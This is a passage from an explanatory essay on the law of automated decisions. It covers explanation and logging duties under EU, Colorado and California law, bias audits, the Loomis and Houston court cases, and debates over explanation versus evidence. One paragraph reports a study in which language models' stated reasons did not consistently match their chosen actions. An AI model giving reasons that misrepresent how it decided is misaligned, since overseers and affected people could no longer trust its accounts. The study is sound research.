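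National governments seem reluctant to change Article 22. In February 2026, their representatives discussed a draft, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). It appears to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Legislators dealt with the AI part of the package separately, and by June the two parts had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The German security company usd, in its guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement on the rest in the first half of 2027. Until then, Articles 15 and 22 apply in their original form. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, relaxed its own version of Article 22 in 2025.

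### When an employee makes the final decision

Suppose a loan officer reads the score, considers the whole file and then refuses the loan. Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply, but Article 86 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, and high-risk systems include ones that assess people's creditworthiness. If the decision significantly affects the applicant and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

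She might learn that the officer saw a score of 0.30 and relied heavily on it. But Article 86 does not entitle her to the model or its logs, so she could not check how the system produced the score or whether the officer considered anything else.

It is also unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For lending models, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that its model does not count as high-risk until then. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that legislators could have postponed the right too but did not.

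### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026) covers software that "materially influences" important decisions about people, including those on loans, jobs and housing. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

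Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the company must describe the software's role in plain language. The applicant can ask to see her data, correct factual mistakes and have a person reconsider the decision. She could therefore remove the extra zero and get a new decision even if she never learned how the model worked. If the company ignored her, the law would not give her a new right to sue. The state's attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that legislators also dropped the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

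California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025 and gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. People will be able to ask a business about the logic of its system and how the business used the output in their case. The rules cover lending, but the privacy law behind them exempts data that financial institutions handle under a federal banking law. The rules may therefore give little information to someone refused a loan by a bank and much more to a job applicant.

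### Records that go to regulators

The EU's AI Act requires much more recording than American credit law does. The Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and major changes, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that the Act does not prescribe a format or particular fields. A lender could meet these purposes with logs that leave out something needed for a replay, such as the random seed. Article 12 also does not specifically require a hash chain or any other way to show that nobody has altered the log.

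Companies must keep the logs for at least six months. That may be too short for an applicant who first complains to the lender, then to a regulator, and only then finds an expert. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records they already hold under financial services law, which may require a longer period. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months, but does not specifically mention the model. Colorado's new law will require companies to keep for three years the records they need to show compliance.

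The AI Act also requires technical documentation, which must cover the system's general logic, main design choices and the relevance of its parameters, according to Annex IV on the European Commission's website. This documentation describes the system as a whole, so a regulator could learn what version 7 was supposed to do without learning why it gave this applicant 0.30. For a neural network, even the general description may be uncertain, since Mahale found that defensible analyses of one model could support conflicting statements.

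The applicant does not receive the logs or the documentation. Regulators can demand them, and bodies that enforce equality law can get access through the regulator responsible for the AI Act. If the documents do not show whether someone's rights were violated, these bodies can ask that regulator to organise a test of the system. An equality body could therefore obtain evidence about the lender's model that the applicant could not, but only if it took up the matter.

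Most of these duties are still in the future:

| EU duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Explanation under the GDPR | Now |
| Explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act | Since 2 August 2026, with the doubt described above |
| Logs and documentation for lending and hiring systems | From 2 December 2027 |
| Logs and documentation for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

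Many existing systems may avoid the duties for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the duties begin only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that introduced version 7 in November 2027 could keep using it without the required logs. If it retrained the model a year later, the applicant and the lender might disagree about whether the change was significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

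Some countries may also lack a regulator to inspect the records. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported that several had not yet appointed the authorities that would supervise certain AI systems.

### Tests by someone outside the company

The AI Act does not generally require an outside audit before a lender uses a credit model. The model's provider assesses its own compliance, and a regulator may test the system later.

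New York City requires independent audits only of software that helps employers make hiring and promotion decisions. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool before using it.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio. A group's impact ratio is the share of its members who scored above the median for the whole sample, divided by the same share for the highest-scoring group. If 60% of men and 45% of women score above the median, the ratio for women is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them.

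Like ProPublica's study of COMPAS, such an audit can reveal a pattern across many people but cannot explain one person's score. Employers do not have to meet a minimum ratio, and the audit does not have to cover age or disability. Maria, the 58-year-old in Stewart's example, could therefore face a fully audited tool that no one had checked for the problem she found. A comparison at the median could also miss a gap among the highest scores, where it matters most if the employer interviews only the best 5%.

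The usefulness of a test also depends on whether its result has legal consequences. In American lending law, people have long used statistical gaps between groups to argue that a neutral-looking policy has an unjustified "disparate impact". In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. Under the proposal, lenders would still have to give applicants reasons in writing, but an outsider who found a racial gap in a lender's approvals could do less with the finding.

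### The company that owes the explanation may not have the evidence

In the examples so far, the lender owned the model, held the file and sent the letter, but often several companies are involved. A lender might buy its scores from a software company, which uses another company's language model to read bank statements. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) pointed out that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Its systems may log an AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the instructions, the retrieved documents or the threshold. The supplier may also update the model without the lender recording the change.

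The *SCHUFA* judgment deals with part of this problem. The Court of Justice was concerned that a lender generally lacks the information needed to explain a score it bought, while the agency that has the information could claim that it made no decision. Because the Court treated the score as a decision, the applicant can seek the explanation from the agency, although the agency may depend on suppliers of its own.

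Under the AI Act, the applicant asks the lender for an explanation, but the system's provider must build in logging. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The lender's duty has the same limit. If the relevant logs are on the servers of the company that runs the language model, both the lender and the provider could say that they had kept every log they controlled.

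Contracts could close this gap. Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. In July 2026, legislators made breaches of this duty subject to fines, but the duty does not apply to lending systems until December 2027. Colorado will require developers to give their customers technical documentation and tell them about important updates. Neither law specifically requires suppliers to keep every old version for a replay.

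Suppose the lender refuses the applicant in May, the company running the language model replaces it in June, and the applicant asks in September why she was refused. The lender holds her file and the score. The software company holds the scoring rules but did not store the summary of her bank statements that the rules used. The new model may summarise the statements differently, so the lender and the software company could give her the real reasons only if they had agreed before May to keep the summary and record which model wrote it.

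## Does evidence do more than explanation to hold organisations to account?

The law mostly gives a refused applicant reasons and leaves the evidence to regulators. If evidence is what wins disputes, she is at a disadvantage. To investigate this, Stewart collected 168 court and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 in which someone challenged an algorithm's part in a decision. The cases come from 19 countries and cover jobs, housing, credit, healthcare, welfare, policing and online platforms.

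Claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had full or partial access to evidence (93%), and in one of the 11 where they had none (9%). In that one case, California's unemployment agency reversed a mass lockout after a public outcry. Claimants had full access if they obtained the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. They had partial access if they obtained outputs or could infer a pattern from group data. A case counted as a success if it ended in a judgment, court order or formal finding against the organisation, or in a settlement of at least $50,000.

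Stewart also coded how well the organisation had explained its decision:

| Explanation | Successes with access to evidence | Successes without access |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 (94%) | 0 of 4 |
| General | 34 of 37 (92%) | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 (94%) | 0 of 4 |

Claimants who had evidence did equally well with a detailed explanation or with none. Four claimants received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

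### How much the figures can show

Stewart does not claim that access caused the successes. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and plaintiffs with strong cases are more likely both to obtain documents and to win. The sample also favours successes, because its sources included regulators' consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000, nearly all of which count as successes by definition. Government agencies had access to evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, so there are no agency cases without access for comparison.

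One researcher did all the coding, and the rule for borderline cases favours the result. The researcher coded claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific claim, such as that the system penalised people over 50, and as having no access if they could say only that the system was biased. Weak cases were therefore more likely to end up in the group without access.

The group without access is also very small, and its reported size varies. The main results give 11 resolved cases without access, the table on explanations gives 13, and the appendix lists 14, along with 101 resolved cases with access, of which 94 succeeded. The text describes three lost cases as failures despite access, but the appendix records them as having had no access. These discrepancies hardly change the gap between the two groups, but the reasons for individual losses matter when one group is so small.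 Three of the 13 losing cases without access concerned Uber or Lyft drivers and ended in rulings on arbitration, which might have gone the same way whatever evidence the drivers had.

The finding about explanations is weaker still. Only seven claimants with access lost, and six of those cases concerned online platforms and were decided on a separate legal question. A better explanation could therefore have prevented at most one loss. The study also covers only people who brought a challenge, so it would miss anyone whose letter led them to spot a wrong figure and get it corrected, or to realise that the refusal was fair.

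The six platform cases do show a limit on what evidence can achieve. Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. According to Stewart, courts examined the platforms' algorithms in detail in all six cases and still ruled against the claimants because of this immunity. A loan applicant with every log and a copy of the model could also lose if the lender had done nothing unlawful.

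However, "full access" seems to overstate the access available in some of these cases. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the US Supreme Court held that the claimants' allegations did not amount to aiding terrorism. The Court did not rely on Section 230, and the case ended before the claimants could obtain internal evidence.

### Two secret formulas in court

Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, which rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the rating among the reasons for refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years under supervision.

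In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check his COMPAS assessment because the company that made it kept the formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument because the report listed 21 questions and answers about him, such as how often the police had arrested him, so he could check those and argue that the scores were wrong. He still could not find out how COMPAS turned the answers into scores.

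The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence. Each report must also warn judges that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that some studies suggest it may overrate the risk posed by minority offenders.

The court also relied on an after-the-fact account from the trial judge, who had said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. Nobody could test this claim, because the judge could not sentence Loomis again without having seen the scores. But it may well have been true, since Loomis's lawyer said he would not have challenged the sentence if it had made no reference to COMPAS.

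Stewart writes that the court acknowledged the tool's opacity as "a significant problem", but the phrase comes from a separate opinion by Justice Abrahamson, who was describing the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS. The lawyers could answer few of the judges' questions about it, and the court had refused a brief from the company. Stewart also codes Loomis as having no access to evidence, although he had his individual risk score, which the coding guide counts as partial access.

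Teachers in Houston had more success challenging a secret formula. Their school district rated them with software from the company SAS, which compared the progress of each teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average. For several years, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Education Week (2017) reported that neither the teachers nor the district could see how SAS calculated the scores.

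The teachers' union sued, and the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered the evidence in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). A teacher's score depended on the data of other teachers' students, so she could not verify it from her own records. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores. The district did not audit the scores. It also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because doing so would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

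The district had given the teachers explanations, including a general description of the method and a guide to reading their reports. The court held that these explanations were not enough. It followed an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers had heard how the laboratory worked and could question its director, but they could not get a retest because the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples.

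The teachers won only this part of the argument, and the ruling allowed their claim to go to trial without deciding it. The court rejected their claim that the scores were too unreliable to judge teachers rationally, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". It suggested that the remedy for a secret formula was to drop the policy and let SAS keep the formula secret. In October 2017, the district agreed to stop using the system and pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

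The two courts applied the same constitutional guarantee of due process to different facts. Loomis could check the answers about himself, and the Wisconsin court found that the judge had given his scores little or no weight. In Houston, the scores were central to the district's policy, and the court did not believe that an official could freely ignore them.

The Houston case, which is not in Stewart's list, complicates the pattern. The teachers succeeded because they could not get the evidence they needed. Missing evidence had counted against the accused in the Post Office prosecutions, but it counts against an organisation when the law requires that organisation to make its decisions checkable.

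### When an audit changes nothing

Most people cannot hire an expert, so they depend on someone else to check the systems that make decisions about them. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) points out that an audit does not guarantee accountability, because a court, regulator or campaign group still has to understand and use the information it produces.

The quality of that information depends on the auditor's independence and access. An auditor who needs the company's cooperation, or hopes to be hired again, has a reason to avoid awkward questions. Diakopoulos would call a check by the product's own developers an evaluation, not an audit. Audits also miss some harms because they appear only over a long period.

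An audit also needs a standard, and a vague one can support almost any conclusion. For example, a judge who knew only that California's prison department had validated COMPAS would have learned very little. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited two studies of the tool done for the department. In 2007, researchers found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. In 2010, others called it reliable, although its scale for violent crime fell short of the conventional standard for accuracy.

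Critics use the term "audit-washing" for audits that make a system look trustworthy without testing it properly. The risk is greater when an audit brings legal benefits. Goodman and Trehu (2023) note in *Algorithmic Auditing* that consulting firms such as KPMG and Deloitte already sell audits of algorithms, and that a law could make an audit a condition of immunity from liability. A lenient audit would then protect a company from legal claims by people it had harmed. Even without immunity, an employer in New York City can truthfully advertise that its hiring software has been audited, even if the audit found a large gap between groups.

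Sound findings can also have little effect. The Wisconsin court knew about ProPublica's findings on race and COMPAS. In response, it added a warning to sentencing reports but still let judges use the tool. Diakopoulos advises auditors to state their questions, thresholds and sampling limits clearly, which makes the findings harder for the company to dispute, but someone with the power to change the system still has to act on them.

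### Why people are owed reasons

People need information about decisions for more than winning disputes. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2021), argues that they need explanations to look after their interests when dealing with institutions that have power over them. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of someone whose health insurance request fails because of an existing illness. The person cannot change the illness, but knowing the reason can lead them to try another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system. A log of the model's calculations would help them much less.

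Giving reasons also treats the person as someone to whom the institution must answer. In the Houston case, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas quoted a Supreme Court ruling that fair procedures are meant both to reduce mistakes and to give people the sense that the government has dealt with them fairly. An organisation that sent an expert all its records and told the applicant nothing might reduce mistakes, but it would probably not make the applicant feel fairly treated.

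Taylor doubts that opaque systems can give the kind of explanation people want. A friend who asks why you stole a car wants to know your motive, not how you broke the window. A neural network may have nothing that corresponds to a motive. Taylor follows Vredenburgh in holding that a right to explanation exists only if its benefits justify the burden of providing it, and suggests judging automated systems by their outcomes instead.

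Explanations can also increase the power of the organisation that gives them. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they would have to change to get their child back, such as moving house or starting mental health treatment. The advice helps them if it is correct, but they cannot question how it relates to their child's safety, and they can hardly refuse it with so much at stake. An explanation meant to empower parents therefore gives the state control over their private lives.

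Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that post-hoc explanations may also shift blame. A program that gives reasons can seem responsible for a decision, which draws attention away from the company that built it. A loan applicant who learns that she would have been approved with smaller debts can seem to have had control over the result, even if she was refused because a clerk added a zero to her debt figure. The argument is plausible but largely untested. Lima and colleagues cite earlier studies in support, including one in which people blamed an AI system for bail decisions about as much as human judges, but they did not run an experiment testing whether adding an explanation shifts blame.

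### Holding an organisation to its stated reasons

A reason that played no part in a decision can still be useful if the organisation has to stand by it. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) starts from Bovens's idea that an actor gives an account of its conduct to a forum. The paper argues that the forum judges the account it receives because it cannot observe what happened inside the actor. On this view, an auditor can learn which values a language model appeals to from its stated reasons, even if the model wrote them after the decision.

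They tested this with three small models. They trained one version of each on common social norms and another on inverted versions of those norms, then gave them dilemmas such as whether a digital assistant should reveal a user's secret to the user's partner. The models trained on inverted norms gave more self-interested reasons, so the reasons partly reflected the training. But the stated reasons did not consistently match the chosen actions, and changing the model's instructions could override the effect of the training.

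A model's stated reasons commit it to little if they change with its instructions, but the lender can commit itself to a reason. If it adopts the statement "we refuse people who owe more than a year's income", a regulator can look for borrowers who owed more and got loans. If there are many, the lender has to explain why it treated this applicant differently. The statement would be worth checking even if the model had reached 0.30 in some other way, but the regulator would need access to the other borrowers' files.

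### Justifying the system instead

Some philosophers think that the argument over explanation and evidence neglects whether the decision was right. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which make an act right. They argue that an explanation should give the motivating reasons and that post-hoc methods cannot do this. A justification needs only normative reasons, and would show that the system's distribution of expected benefits and harms is ethically acceptable.

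Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that decides who receives donated organs. Patients could understand exactly how it ranked them and still object to who lived and who died as a result. If a simple, fair and fully transparent model also lowered the chances of anyone who drove a red sports car, people would trust it less after learning this. Babic and colleagues also point to medicines that scientists do not fully understand, as London did in defending opaque medical models. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

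People trust medicines because of clinical trials and the regulators who check them. A lender that calls its model reliable and fair without letting anyone test it has not earned the same trust. Justifying the whole system also doesn't show that an individual decision was right. A lender with an excellent policy might still refuse an applicant because of a typing error.

Pamuk wants governments to justify their systems to the public, in terms ordinary people can understand and by standards chosen through politics. One of Pamuk's examples is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. An AI tool searches foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups, and officials then revoke visas. According to news reports, there were 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. If the government published the phrases the tool looks for, students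 would learn what to avoid writing, but that would not settle whether the government should be searching their posts at all or who is responsible for mistakes.

Britain's 2020 exam grades show how a public argument of this kind can work. The pandemic had stopped exams, so officials graded students with an algorithm that took schools' expected performance into account. Taylor reports that this lowered grades at underperforming schools and caused a public outcry. The officials abandoned the algorithm. People could understand the rule and see whom it harmed, and they objected to the rule itself. This is much harder when a private lender's rule is secret and each applicant sees only her own refusal, so Pamuk's proposal suits governments better than companies.

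### Is this a double standard?

People also give reasons that had nothing to do with their choices, as shoppers did when explaining their choice of stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics therefore hold software to an unrealistic standard. A loan officer explains a refusal in terms of beliefs and aims, and isn't expected to describe the brain activity behind it. Similarly, Babic and colleagues note that an American appeal court checks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to discover the judge's true motives.

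Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms than for people. Stewart gives practical reasons to treat software differently. A lawyer can cross-examine a loan officer but not a model. One model may also decide thousands of cases in the same way, so a single fault can harm many people. Pamuk adds that software can reinforce its own patterns. When people change their lives to satisfy it, its predictions become more accurate, and it becomes harder to reform.

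The charge of a double standard is convincing against banning a model until researchers can describe its whole internal mechanism, but much less so against requiring records and tests. The judge who sentenced Loomis could not decide the case again without the COMPAS scores, but a lender can run its model again without the extra zero. Requiring that test holds software to a standard that people could not meet, but only because the evidence is so much easier to get from software.
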